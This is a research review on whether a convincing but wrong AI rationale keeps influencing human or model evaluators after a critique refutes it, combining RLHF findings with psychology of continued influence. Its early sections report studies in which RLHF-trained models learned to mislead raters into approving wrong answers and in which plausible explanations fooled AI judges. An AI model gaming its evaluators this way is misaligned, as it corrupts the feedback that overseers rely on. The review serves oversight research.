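# Whether a convincing but wrong AI rationale keeps its influence after it has been refuted

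## What it means for a refuted rationale to keep its influence

An AI system often gives a rationale with its answer, either an explanation of how it reached the answer or an argument that the answer is right. An evaluator, which may be a person or another AI model, reads both and judges the answer. Because a rationale can read well and still support a wrong answer, some review procedures add a critique that points out alleged flaws. By the time the critique arrives, the evaluator may have already read the rationale and partly decided on a verdict. Psychologists have long known that people keep using information after it has been retracted, and evaluators of AI output could do the same.

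Suppose a grader has three minutes to check a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about a long story. The model has picked the wrong option, and its rationale quotes a real line from the story but draws a natural, false conclusion from it. Convinced, the grader puts the chance that the answer is right at 75% and approves it. The grader then reads a critique pointing out that a different character speaks the quoted line and that a later page contradicts the conclusion. The grader checks, agrees, and lowers the estimate to 25%. The review has caught the error, but an equally careful grader who saw the same answer and critique without the rationale might have gone down to 10%. If so, the rationale still raises the first grader's estimate by 15 percentage points, even though that grader has read and accepted the reason it is wrong.

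### Why it matters when judgments train models

Ratings like these often feed back into the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, usually train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the true reward (whether the answer is correct), the human reward (how people judge it under time pressure) and the training reward (an automatic stand-in for the human reward). Outputs that fool human raters tend to score well on the training reward too. When the researchers trained two small language models this way, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. On reading-comprehension questions, with a reward model built for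 that task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On programming problems, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

Models that evaluate answers have a similar weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation. An ordinary after-the-fact justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by an average of 12.7 points, and a step-by-step reasoning trace lowered it by 13.8. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, between 36% and 39% passed with a plausible one. Only 10% passed with text that looked like an explanation but had no content. The effect varied a lot between judges, and two of the 14 rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

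Both experiments measured how much a first reading of the rationale changes an evaluator's judgment. Neither followed the rationale with a message exposing the error, so they don't show how much of that change a good critique would undo.

### The terms

A refutation is any later message, whether a correction, a retraction, a debunking or a sound critique, showing that the rationale or its answer is wrong. A critique counts only if it is sound, because evaluators are right to dismiss a mistaken one. Residual influence is the difference in final judgment between evaluators who read the rationale and its refutation and evaluators who never read the rationale but got the same corrective information.

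Psychologists have named several related effects. The continued influence effect occurs when people still use information in their reasoning after it has been clearly retracted. In the classic experiment, readers of a story about a warehouse fire kept blaming gas cylinders after learning from a later message that the cylinders were never there. Belief perseverance occurs when people keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Anchoring occurs when people's judgments shift toward a value or judgment they met first. Research on supervising AI systems uses two set-ups for presenting arguments to a judge. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for a single answer, while in debate two AI advisers argue for opposing answers.

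### Four groups and two formulas

To measure residual influence, an experimenter needs four groups: one reads only the rationale, one reads only the refutation, one reads both, and one reads neither. Each group needs different people, because someone who has read the rationale can no longer serve in a group that hasn't. A single model judge can be tested under all four conditions on the same item in separate runs, provided nothing carries over between runs.

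Write $M_{00}$ for the mean final belief in the wrong answer when evaluators read neither message, $M_{10}$ for the rationale only, $M_{01}$ for the refutation only and $M_{11}$ for both. Then

$$\text{residual influence} = M_{11} - M_{01}$$

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{M_{11} - M_{01}}{M_{10} - M_{00}}$$

The denominator of the second formula is the rationale's effect when nothing refutes it. An invented example, on a scale from 0 (surely wrong) to 100 (surely right):

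| Mean belief in the wrong answer (invented numbers) | No refutation | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 30 | 18 |
| Rationale | 60 | 27 |

The rationale alone lifts belief by 30 points, from 30 to 60. Evaluators who read the refutation end at 27 if they also saw the rationale and at 18 if they didn't. The residual influence is 9 points, and the retained share is 9/30, or 30%.

Comparing people only with their own starting point can hide any amount of residual influence if the refutation is strong enough. This is because the refutation both counters the rationale and gives independent evidence against the answer. Among people who never saw the rationale, that evidence lowered the figure by 12 points, from 30 to 18. The last group would have started at about 30, then rose to 60 and fell to 27 after the refutation. A review team that had only this group's figures would see a final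 value below the starting point and could wrongly conclude that none of the rationale's influence remained.

For training, the 9-point difference between the ratings matters more than how low both are, because reinforcement learning responds to differences in score between outputs. If developers used the rating after the critique as the reward, the same wrong answer would receive a reward of 27 with the persuasive rationale and 18 without it, so training would still favor writing the rationale.

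The retained share is undefined when the rationale had no initial effect and unstable when that effect was small. It can also be negative if evaluators who feel misled mark the answer lower than people who never saw the rationale. Reporting the residual in points as well avoids most of these problems.

### What goes wrong without the refutation-only group

Psychologists often leave out a group that reads only the correction. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes the standard laboratory design, in which one group reads a false claim and its correction, and the control group reads neither. *Did he or didn't he?*, a set of experiments on impressions of a fictional man, adds a group that reads the claim without a retraction, but not one that reads the retraction alone.

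The omission can also inflate the apparent influence, because a refutation has to mention what it refutes. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran two online versions of the warehouse-fire experiment with a refutation-only group. This group read only that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas cylinders had been empty, yet they mentioned paint and cylinders about as often as people who had read the original claim and then its correction. By the usual standard, the corrected readers showed continued influence because they kept mentioning a cause they knew had been withdrawn, but their residual influence, as defined above, was close to zero. The groups had little more than 50 people each, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but the result is enough to justify including the extra group.

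A study of French voters shows how much the baseline can matter. In *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 2,480 people to read misleading statements on immigration by the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same points, both, or nothing. Among participants who had overestimated unemployment among migrants beforehand, the misleading statements raised the intention to vote for Le Pen by 8 percentage points compared with reading nothing, the statements plus figures raised it by 7, and the figures alone raised it by 5. The figures alone apparently had this effect because reading any text about immigration made the issue more prominent in people's minds. The right baseline for the group that read both is therefore the group that read only the figures. Against that baseline,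 the misleading statements kept 2 of their 8 points after fact-checking, or 25% of their effect, rather than the 88% implied by comparison with reading nothing. The exact percentages deserve little trust because they rest on point estimates from one subgroup.

### Persuasion, disbelief and forgetting

The difference $M_{10} - M_{00}$ measures how much a rationale initially persuades evaluators. It does not measure how much of that effect remains after a refutation. A rationale that initially moves evaluators by 30 points may have no effect once it is refuted, or it may keep the full 30-point effect.

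Disbelief in the refutation is harder to separate from continued influence. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) had people read a story about a minibus accident that first described the passengers as elderly and later retracted this. Over 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, as Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) report in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*. Those who disbelieved it went on using the false detail about as often as people who had received no correction. Similarly, a grader who thinks the critic is wrong does not consider the rationale refuted. This can be reasonable, and Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, treat continued influence as rational when the source of the retraction is less credible than the source of the original claim, and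 as irrational otherwise.

Forgetting takes longer to affect belief. Swire-Thompson and colleagues asked 612 people to rate false claims, corrected the claims for about two thirds of them, and tested everyone immediately and again a month later. Participants remembered that a claim was false but believed it anyway in 7.0% of cases right after the corrections and 6.2% a month later. The share of cases in which they believed a claim and misremembered being told it was true rose from 4.1% to 15.6%. So the return to belief over the month came mostly from forgetting the correction. A grader who re-rates an answer two minutes after reading the critique has had little time to forget it. Forgetting also cannot fully explain why refuted claims keep their influence, since *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that the influence occurs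 even when people remember the retraction well.

The two-by-two design cannot by itself distinguish between these causes. In the invented example, the group means would also be 27 and 18 if 30% of evaluators dismissed the critique entirely and the other 70% accepted it and ended at about 12.9 whether or not they had seen the rationale. The dismissers would stay at 60 if they had read the rationale and at 30 if they had not. The same 9-point difference could therefore mean that everyone keeps a little of the rationale's influence, or that a minority keeps all of it and the rest keep none. A reviewer would want a more credible or better argued critique in the second case, but a different remedy in the first.

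Experimenters can ask people whether they remember the refutation and whether they accept it, and then look only at those who say yes to both. This helps, but reading the rationale may affect who accepts the refutation, so the accepters who read the rationale may not be comparable with the accepters who didn't. Experimenters should therefore first report the difference between those who read the rationale and those who didn't across all participants, and treat the breakdown by acceptance as a clue to the cause.

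### What each kind of measure catches

Many review processes record a verdict of accept or reject, which is a coarse measure of influence. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how sure they were that an output was right, in steps of 25 from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. An evaluator who ends at 50% instead of 0% has moved half the scale, but the verdict is still a rejection. Near the threshold, even a small remaining influence can change the verdict. Verdicts on correct and wrong answers also need to be analyzed separately. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, explanations made judges accept more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points while their rejection of wrong answers fell by about 13.

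Confidence ratings show changes in confidence that don't cross the threshold. But Wen and colleagues warn against reading their ratings as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

A refutation often leaves in place the inferences that people drew from the claim. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had people read a news article about a fictional fraud, and some of them then read a correction. The correction reversed belief in the fraud more easily than it reversed readers' conclusions about the character of the person involved. The grader from the opening case could likewise accept that the rationale misattributed a quotation but keep the understanding of the plot they took from it, or the impression that this model reads closely. The dissertation *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*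 concludes that research looking only at the accuracy of beliefs has probably overestimated how well corrections work.

In the French experiment, official figures moved factual knowledge towards the truth even in people who had just read Le Pen's statements. Her conclusion from the false numbers, that refugees come for economic reasons, was harder to correct. The statements alone raised belief in it by 13 points, and the statements with the figures still raised it by 7. The figures alone had no significant effect, so roughly half of the influence seems to have survived. Intention to vote for Le Pen rose by an average of 5 points with or without the fact-check. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, also found that false claims continued to affect attitudes towards politicians, even when they were corrected immediately. For a grader, a refuted rationale might still affect how closely they check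 the same model's next answer, and a study that measures only the corrected rating would miss this.

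## Why influence might remain: the competing accounts

Psychologists have several explanations for why a refuted claim keeps some of its influence, and each suggests a different remedy. For example, a reminder should help evaluators who forget the critique, but it will do little for those with sensible doubts about the critic, who will benefit more from better evidence. Model updating and retrieval failure come from research on retracted news reports, where they are the most discussed explanations. Anchoring comes from research on numerical judgment, and the idea that people generate their own support for a claim comes from research on discredited evidence. More recently, some researchers have argued that some continued influence is not an error. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same reader.

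### Model updating

Someone reading about an event combines the text with prior knowledge, inferences and feelings to build a situation model, a mental picture of what happened and why. In the usual experiments, the false claim supplies the cause of the event, and a bare retraction removes that cause without offering another. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, summarize the idea that people hold on to the retracted cause because they prefer a coherent but wrong model to a correct but incomplete one.

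*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) notes that readers may find it hard to remove one piece from a finished mental model, or may avoid doing so because it is uncomfortable to leave an event unexplained. *Vaccination against misinformation* adds that this discomfort might lower belief in the retraction. Doubting the retraction would let readers keep their explanation, but in the data it would look like ordinary distrust of the source.

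In the opening example, the grader's model answer rested on a misattributed line from a story. The rationale gave the grader a reading of the scene in which the wrong option made sense. A critique saying only "a different character speaks this line" removes the support for that reading but doesn't explain what the scene is about. A critique that also names the right option and explains why the scene supports it gives the grader another reading to replace the first.

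The model-updating account therefore predicts that a refuted claim will keep more influence if it was central to the explanation, and less if the refutation offers an alternative. Hey and colleagues review earlier experiments that found both patterns, although an alternative often failed to remove the influence completely. The account also predicts more influence when the claim connected other information into a coherent story. Experiments on impressions of people have given mixed results, and *Did he or didn't he?* suggests this may be because many of them present unrelated behaviors that the retracted claim doesn't connect. If so, a rationale that ties the whole question into one story should keep more influence after refutation than a few separate remarks supporting the same answer.

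### Retrieval failure

On the retrieval account, the reader stores both the claim and its refutation but sometimes fails to recall the refutation when making a judgment. The claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, but recalling the refutation takes deliberate effort. The grader might think of the quoted line while rating the answer and feel that it fits, without recalling that the critique had refuted it.

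A memory-based account predicts more influence after a delay, when people are distracted, or when repetition has made the claim very familiar. Hey and colleagues cite experiments in which greater familiarity with the claim and poorer recollection of the retraction were both associated with stronger continued influence. A conference abstract, *Exploring Memory Mechanisms Underlying the Continued Influence Effect*, describes a computer model whose simulations produce the effect from memory processes. Such simulations show that memory processes could be enough to produce the effect, but not that they produce it in people.

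The effect also occurs in people who remember the retraction well, which counts against the retrieval account. Its defenders can reply that it is easier to remember a retraction when an experimenter asks about it than to think of it unprompted while answering a different question. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, because a memory question at the end of an experiment then can't show whether people thought of the retraction while answering the earlier questions.

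### Anchoring

Anchoring can occur without a story or a cause. The anchor for the final rating can be a confidence stated with the rationale or a first estimate the rationale leads the evaluator to form, such as the grader's 75%.

Psychologists explain the pull of an anchor in two main ways. On the insufficient-adjustment explanation, people start from the anchor and move away from it, stopping at the first value that seems acceptable. The grader comes down from 75% and stops at 25%, which seems low enough given the critique. Someone who started from 30% would stop sooner, at a lower value. If this explanation is right, more time or a reason to be accurate should lead to more adjustment and bring their estimates closer together.

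The selective-recall explanation is that when the grader first considers whether the answer could be right, passages that fit it come to mind. These passages are still the easiest to recall after the critique, so the final estimate draws on a biased sample of the story. More effort wouldn't correct this unless the grader searched specifically for passages that count against the answer.

Both explanations predict that a number could have some lasting influence even without an argument to support it. They also imply that an evaluator who records a rating before seeing the critique may anchor on that rating, regardless of the rationale's quality.

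### Reasons that readers add themselves

Graders may think of their own evidence for a rationale as they read it. For example, a grader who reads that a character acted out of jealousy may remember an earlier quarrel that seems to confirm it. The rationale never mentioned the quarrel, so a critique of the rationale probably won't either. The grader can then accept every point in the critique and still have a reason to believe the wrong answer.

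With self-generated support, the reader has drawn a new conclusion and now treats it as a separate reason. Selective recall is similar, but there the influence lasts because the supporting facts are easy to think of at the moment of judgment. If self-generated support is the cause, the influence should be larger in people who explained the answer to themselves before the refutation, and it should shrink if the refutation addresses the reasons they came up with.

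Self-generated support also overlaps with model updating, because a situation model includes the reader's own inferences. Hey and colleagues measured continued influence with a questionnaire containing one statement that repeated the retracted claim and five that readers could only infer from it, such as that the accused company should take responsibility. Readers might agree with those five because their model still contains the claim, or because they rejected the claim but kept the conclusions they drew from it. The average of all six statements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

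### Rational discounting

A refutation can also be wrong, because critics misread passages and an AI critic can invent a flaw as fluently as an AI adviser can invent a justification. An evaluator who cannot fully check a critique therefore has good reason to keep part of the belief that the rationale produced.

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.50 that an answer is right, and the rationale raises this to 0.80. A refutation arrives, and after considering both messages the reader gives it an 80% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the rationale is worthless and belief should go back to 0.50. If it is unsound, the rationale stands and belief should stay at 0.80. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

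$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.56$$

Six of the rationale's 30 points remain, and the reader has made no mistake.

The calculation assumes that a sound refutation cancels the rationale completely but gives no further evidence against the answer, and that an unsound one carries no information at all. It also assumes that the reader can't settle the matter by checking. Under these assumptions, someone who never read the rationale stays at 0.50 after the refutation, so the 6 points are residual influence in the sense defined earlier. If $b_0$ is belief without the rationale, $b_1$ is belief with it, and $s$ is the chance that the refutation is sound, then

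$$\text{rational residual} = (1-s)(b_1-b_0)$$

The retained share is $1-s$, or 20% here. A reader who is 95% sure of the refutation should keep 1.5 points, and one who is 50% sure should keep 15.

Most real critiques give evidence against the answer, but this need not change the rationale's remaining influence. Suppose readers think there is a 0.8 chance that the critique is sound, and a sound critique lowers belief in the answer to 0.20 whether or not they saw the rationale. A reader who saw it ends at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32. One who didn't ends at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.26. The difference is still 6 points, although both readers' belief is well below where it started.

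Whether both readers trust the critique equally matters more. Someone who found the rationale convincing has some reason to distrust a message that contradicts it. If that reader gives the critique a 70% chance of being sound and the other gives it 80%, the first reader ends at 0.38 instead of 0.32, and the residual doubles to 12 points. Whether this extra doubt is rational depends on how good the rationale really was as evidence.

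The residual can be much larger if the critic attacks the answer but not the rationale. For example, if a critic is known to flag 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, whatever the rationale, then by Bayes' rule a flag divides the odds that the answer is right by six. A reader at 0.50 drops to about 0.14, and a reader at 0.80 drops to 0.40. About 26 of the original 30 points between them remain, because the flag gives the second reader no reason to think the rationale was bad. A rational evaluator can therefore stay heavily influenced by a false rationale if nobody explains what is wrong with it.

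### Do people discount rationally?

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, model a claim and its retraction as contradictory testimony from sources that may be unreliable. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The conflict could mean that the claim is false or that a source is unreliable, so a rational reader adjusts both their belief in the claim and their trust in the sources. The retraction also usually comes from someone who knows about the claim, so the two reports are not independent.

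The 2019 conference paper by Madsen and colleagues shows how this works in an experiment with 101 people. Participants read four short news reports that contained, depending on their group, no false claim, a claim that the same source later retracted, or a claim that a different source retracted. They also estimated how likely each source was to make an erroneous report if it was reliable and if it was not, and the researchers put these estimates into the network. The network's probability for the claim rose after the first report and stayed above its starting level after the retraction. Part of the adjustment lowered the sources' estimated reliability instead.

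Participants' answers matched this prediction on one measure and contradicted it on another. On comprehension questions about the events, people who had read a claim and its retraction endorsed the claim more than people who had never read it. But when asked directly how probable the claim was, the same people gave figures below the model's starting level. The researchers estimated that starting level from the control group's answers instead of asking participants beforehand, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Even so, rational doubt about the retraction can't easily explain why people reason with a claim they rate as improbable.

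The 2020 paper also reports 101 participants and probably analyzes the same data. On average, participants accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, and they lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other. Many individuals accepted the assumptions, but Connor Desai and colleagues found very few who could carry out the full calculation. An average close to the Bayesian answer is therefore weak evidence that any particular evaluator reached their answer by weighing the sources.

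A later experiment found that belief returned close to its starting level after a correction. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025, *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*) had 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans read that one prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe and that another had cleared the politician. The accusation raised belief in the bribe by 7 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. After the correction, average belief was within 3 points of its starting level in every condition and did not differ significantly from what a Bayesian network predicted from each person's own estimates. The politician's party made no difference to this pattern.

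The accusation had moved people so little that any remaining influence would have been hard to detect. If 20% of its effect had remained, as in the worked example, the residual would have been less than 2 points. The experiment also lacked a group that read only the second prosecutor's statement, and that statement might have lowered belief on its own. The result fits both rational discounting and a small bias hidden by a strong correction. Sanna and colleagues cite an earlier study by two of them that is more informative about the mechanism. It found that people discounted a claim more when the corrector seemed more reliable than the accuser, and were still influenced by it when the corrector seemed less reliable.

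### Revealing the source early or late

Hey and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to separate model updating from retrieval failure. Both accounts allow source credibility to affect the final judgment, so they varied when readers learned about it. If credibility works by shaping the situation model, readers have to learn about it before they build the model, but if it works at retrieval, they only have to learn about it before the final judgment.

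The 435 participants read a news report about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in a river. One man claimed that a pharmaceutical company had illegally dumped toxic waste. Another later said that there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory met all standards. Each man was described as either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading people. After the claim and again after the retraction, participants answered nine questions about how they understood the situation. Half read each man's description just before his statement, and the others read it after answering the questions that followed his statement. After 45 minutes of other tasks, all participants rated their agreement with the claim and with inferences from it.

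The table gives the strength of each link on a standardized scale, where 0 means no link and a minus sign means that more of one goes with less of the other.

| Link to final agreement with the retracted claim | Source revealed early | Source revealed late |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the man who made the claim (total effect) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Credibility of the man who retracted it (total effect) | −0.32 | −0.05 |
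| Reader's understanding before the retraction (direct link) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Reader's understanding after the retraction (direct link) | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Credibility had a clear effect when readers knew it in advance but almost none when they learned it later. In both groups, readers' understanding just after the retraction predicted their final judgment. Hey and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support model updating and are inconsistent with a purely retrieval-based account.

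That conclusion is mostly convincing, but some of the results fit it badly. Only about a quarter of the retractor's effect in the early group (−0.08 out of −0.32) passed through the measured change in understanding. The early group's original understanding also predicted their final judgment directly, about as strongly as their updated understanding did. The researchers think the retraction created a second version of the model and left the first one available in memory. If the two versions compete when people make a judgment, retrieval still matters, even though failing to retrieve the retraction isn't the whole explanation.

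The late group may also have forgotten which source was credible. The credibility ratings can't rule this out, because participants saw the full descriptions again while giving them. But forgetting is less likely to explain another result. The late group learned whether the original informant was credible before reading the retraction, yet this had no detectable effect on how they understood the situation immediately afterwards. They had also treated an informant of unknown credibility much like a highly credible one.

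This is also a problem for rational discounting, which predicts that readers will revise a belief when they learn that its source was a blogger with a history of misleading people, whether they learn this early or late. Only the group told early behaved roughly as predicted. In an AI review, evaluators who learn that a model is unreliable only after absorbing its rationale may not reconsider what they took from it.

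The experiment used a single news story, and every participant in the main part read both the claim and the retraction. The results can therefore explain why some participants agreed with the claim more than others, but they can't show how much participants would have agreed with it if they hadn't read it.

### Watching people read a correction

Eye tracking shows more directly what happens while people read the refutation. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 74 students as they read 12 pairs of short news passages. The first passage gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire. The second did not correct that cause, replaced it with another, such as lightning, or replaced it while explicitly reminding readers of the original report. Afterwards, the students answered questions that measured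 how much they still relied on the original cause in their reasoning.

| Measure (0 to 1) | No retraction | New cause only | New cause with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the original cause | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recall of the original cause | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Recall that the cause had changed | – | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The reminder made the original cause easier to recall but reduced its influence on reasoning. This counts against the simplest familiarity explanation, in which repeating a false claim makes it more influential. But it does not clearly favor model updating over retrieval, because a reminder can help readers notice the conflict and revise their model while reading, and can also help them remember later that the cause had changed. The higher recall score in the last row suggests that they did remember the change.

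Students spent longer on passages with a retraction, even after the researchers adjusted for length, and less time on parts of those passages unrelated to the cause. They read faster when the passage included a reminder, at 219 words per minute compared with 210. So they noticed the correction and gave it attention, but reading time alone did not predict how much they later relied on the original cause. Slower reading was associated with less reliance when there was no reminder and more reliance when there was one. The researchers call this pattern tentative.

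Wong and colleagues also tested working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information over short periods. If people fail to combine a correction with what they read before because they can't hold both in mind, those with better working memory should show less continued influence. The study didn't find this. The researchers count the result against accounts based on integration, including model updating, but note that it doesn't support retrieval accounts either. The result is weak evidence because the two working-memory tests had estimated reliabilities of only 0.31 and 0.35, where 1 would mean no measurement error, and tests that noisy could easily miss a real relationship. Better readers did rely less on the original cause after a retraction, which fits the idea that updating a model takes skill.

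Both kinds of retraction gave readers a new cause, so the experiment couldn't test whether a denial alone leaves a harmful gap in their explanation of the event. It also had no group that never read the original cause, so the score of 0.49 may include a good deal of ordinary guesswork about bushfires, and the amount of residual influence is unknown.

### Telling the accounts apart

Neither 2026 experiment tested anchoring or asked readers which reasons they had added themselves. To separate all the accounts, researchers would need to vary the rationale, the critique and the evaluator's task independently. They would also need to ask evaluators how likely the critique is to be sound, because calculating how much influence is rational requires that estimate. For each account, the table lists results that would favor it and a rival explanation that the experiment would have to rule out. "Influence"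 here means residual influence.

| Observation | Account it would favor | Rival explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A critique that explains the right answer leaves less influence than one that only rejects the wrong answer | Model updating | Evaluators may find the fuller critique more believable |
| Influence grows over several days in people who accepted the critique, and a reminder removes it | Retrieval failure | The reminder may give people new grounds to trust the critique |
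| A bare "75% likely to be right" leaves as much influence as a full rationale | Anchoring | Evaluators may treat the number as expert evidence |
| Extra time or pay for accuracy reduces the pull of that number | Anchoring through insufficient adjustment | Evaluators may use the time to check the answer |
| Searching for facts against the answer reduces the pull, but extra time alone does not | Anchoring through selective recall | The search may turn up new evidence |
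| Evaluators who explain the answer in their own words before the critique keep more influence, unless the critique addresses their reasons | Self-generated support | Explaining may make the original rationale easier to remember |
| Influence matches the evaluator's stated doubt about the critique multiplied by the rationale's initial effect, and disappears once the evaluator can verify the critique | Rational discounting | Evaluators may state doubts to justify a belief they already want to keep |

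## How much retracted information still affects reasoning in the laboratory

Laboratory estimates of how much retracted information still affects reasoning range from almost no effect to a large one. They depend on the story, the questions and the comparison group, and some of the disagreement arises only because researchers have measured different things.

### The warehouse fire

Most experiments on the continued influence effect follow a design from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). They gave American psychology students a booklet of short messages about a warehouse fire, a story borrowed from Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). The students read at their own pace and learned that a short circuit in a closet might have started the fire. One group then read that flammable materials had been carelessly stored in the closet, and later that the closet had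 been empty. The control group read from the start that it was empty. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe this procedure and repeat it in French in *I know it's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*.

Everyone then answered open questions about the facts of the story and their possible explanations, such as what could have caused the explosions. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read the false claim used it more often in their explanations. The difference was a Cohen's *d* of 1.52, meaning that the gap between the group averages was 1.52 times the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the false claim used it more than about 94% of the control group did.

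This experiment is more useful than many later ones because its control group learned the same corrective fact as the other group. Comparing the two groups therefore comes close to measuring residual influence as defined earlier.

Laurent and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their 44 participants read the story online and answered six inference questions by dividing ten points among four possible answers. Out of 60 points, those who had read the false claim gave 21.7 to answers based on it, and the control group gave 15.8. An even split would have given those answers 15 points, so the control group showed little preference for them, and the retracted claim raised the other group's score by about six points. This is a *d* of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. The paper reports that the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.40, but the standard formula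 gives about 0.87 for groups of this size. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

Connor Desai and Reimers found no difference between such groups in their 2018 experiments, described earlier. Laurent and colleagues suggest that those participants processed the correction more carefully because each message stayed on screen for at least ten seconds. A simpler explanation is that the control groups read different texts. The 2018 control group read a correction that mentioned the paint and gas cylinders, while the French control group read only that the closet was empty. The 2018 comparison is closer to AI review, where a critique usually mentions the claim it refutes.

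### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The best-known one on this subject, *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017), covers 6,878 participants. It reports three effects, each measured between a different pair of groups. The table lists them in the notation of the four-group design, where the first digit shows whether people read the false claim and the second whether they read the correction.

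| Effect | Groups compared | Difference | Estimate (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Claim only and neither message | $M_{10} - M_{00}$ | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Debunking | Claim only and claim with correction | $M_{10} - M_{11}$ | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Persistence | Claim with correction and neither message | $M_{11} - M_{00}$ | 0.75 to 1.06 |

Dividing persistence by the original effect suggests that about a third of a false claim's influence survives correction. This estimate is rough because the averages for misinformation, debunking and persistence don't all draw on the same experiments, and each is divided by its own spread of scores. If they came from the same groups, subtracting the debunking effect from the misinformation effect would leave between 1.1 and 1.9, well above the reported persistence.

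Persistence is also measured against people who read neither message, so, as with the French voters, it can differ a good deal from residual influence.

A later meta-analysis found much less persistence. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05, or a *d* of about 0.10 for groups of equal size. It was barely statistically significant (p = .045). Chan and colleagues' estimate is roughly eight to ten times as large.

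Corrections clearly have an effect. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less, or a *d* of about 0.75. This debunking effect measures how much a correction reduces belief, so it can be large even when much of the original influence remains. People who cite it as evidence that corrections work may therefore not disagree with those who cite the persistence effect as evidence that they fail.

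Chan and Albarracin's 2023 meta-analysis of science misinformation concluded that debunking attempts were on average unsuccessful, with a *d* of 0.11 that was not statistically different from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected that this figure pooled two different effects, correction and persistence. Chan and Albarracin confirmed in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that they had reversed the sign of the persistence effects and averaged them with the correction effects. Suppose a false claim raises belief from 30 to 60 and a correction lowers it to 45. The correction effect is 15 (60 minus 45) and the persistence effect is also 15 (45 minus 30), so the combined score is zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's influence.

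The correction effect alone was 0.39, so Butler and colleagues are right that the pooled figure doesn't show that corrections fail. Chan and Albarracin had a practical reason for pooling, since only 28% of the experiments provided both effects. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Results showing ineffective corrections seemed to be missing from the correction studies, and results showing little lasting influence seemed to be missing from the persistence studies. The pooled results looked more balanced, but opposite biases can offset each other in an average without either being corrected. Chan and Albarracin report having seen the same biases in the 2017 data, so the large debunking and persistence effects there could both be too high.

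### Readers who argue for the claim themselves

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis, found that misinformation persisted more and corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the misinformation. The account of self-generated support predicts this, and graders who fill in an argument's missing steps may be doing something similar.

However, the meta-analysis compared results across experiments. Experiments that had people generate reasons may also have used different claims, measures or corrections, so the comparison can't show that generating reasons caused the extra persistence. Experiments that randomly assign people to explain a claim provide better evidence.

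### Another cause, or more detail about the error

A false claim seems to keep its influence mainly when it explains something. Johnson and Seifert reported in a conference paper that readers used discredited information in their inferences when it supplied a cause in a story, but not when the story mentioned the same information only in passing. An AI rationale consists largely of reasons why an answer is right, so it is more like the information that supplied a cause.

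The remedy with the most support is to replace the false cause with another one. Connor Desai and Reimers, in *But where's the evidence?*, review experiments in which readers relied much less on the false cause of the fire once they had evidence of arson. Walter and Murphy found a correlation of 0.55 for corrections that appealed to coherence, compared with 0.35 for corrections overall. But the retractions tested by Wong and colleagues all supplied a new cause, and they only partly reduced reasoning from the original one.

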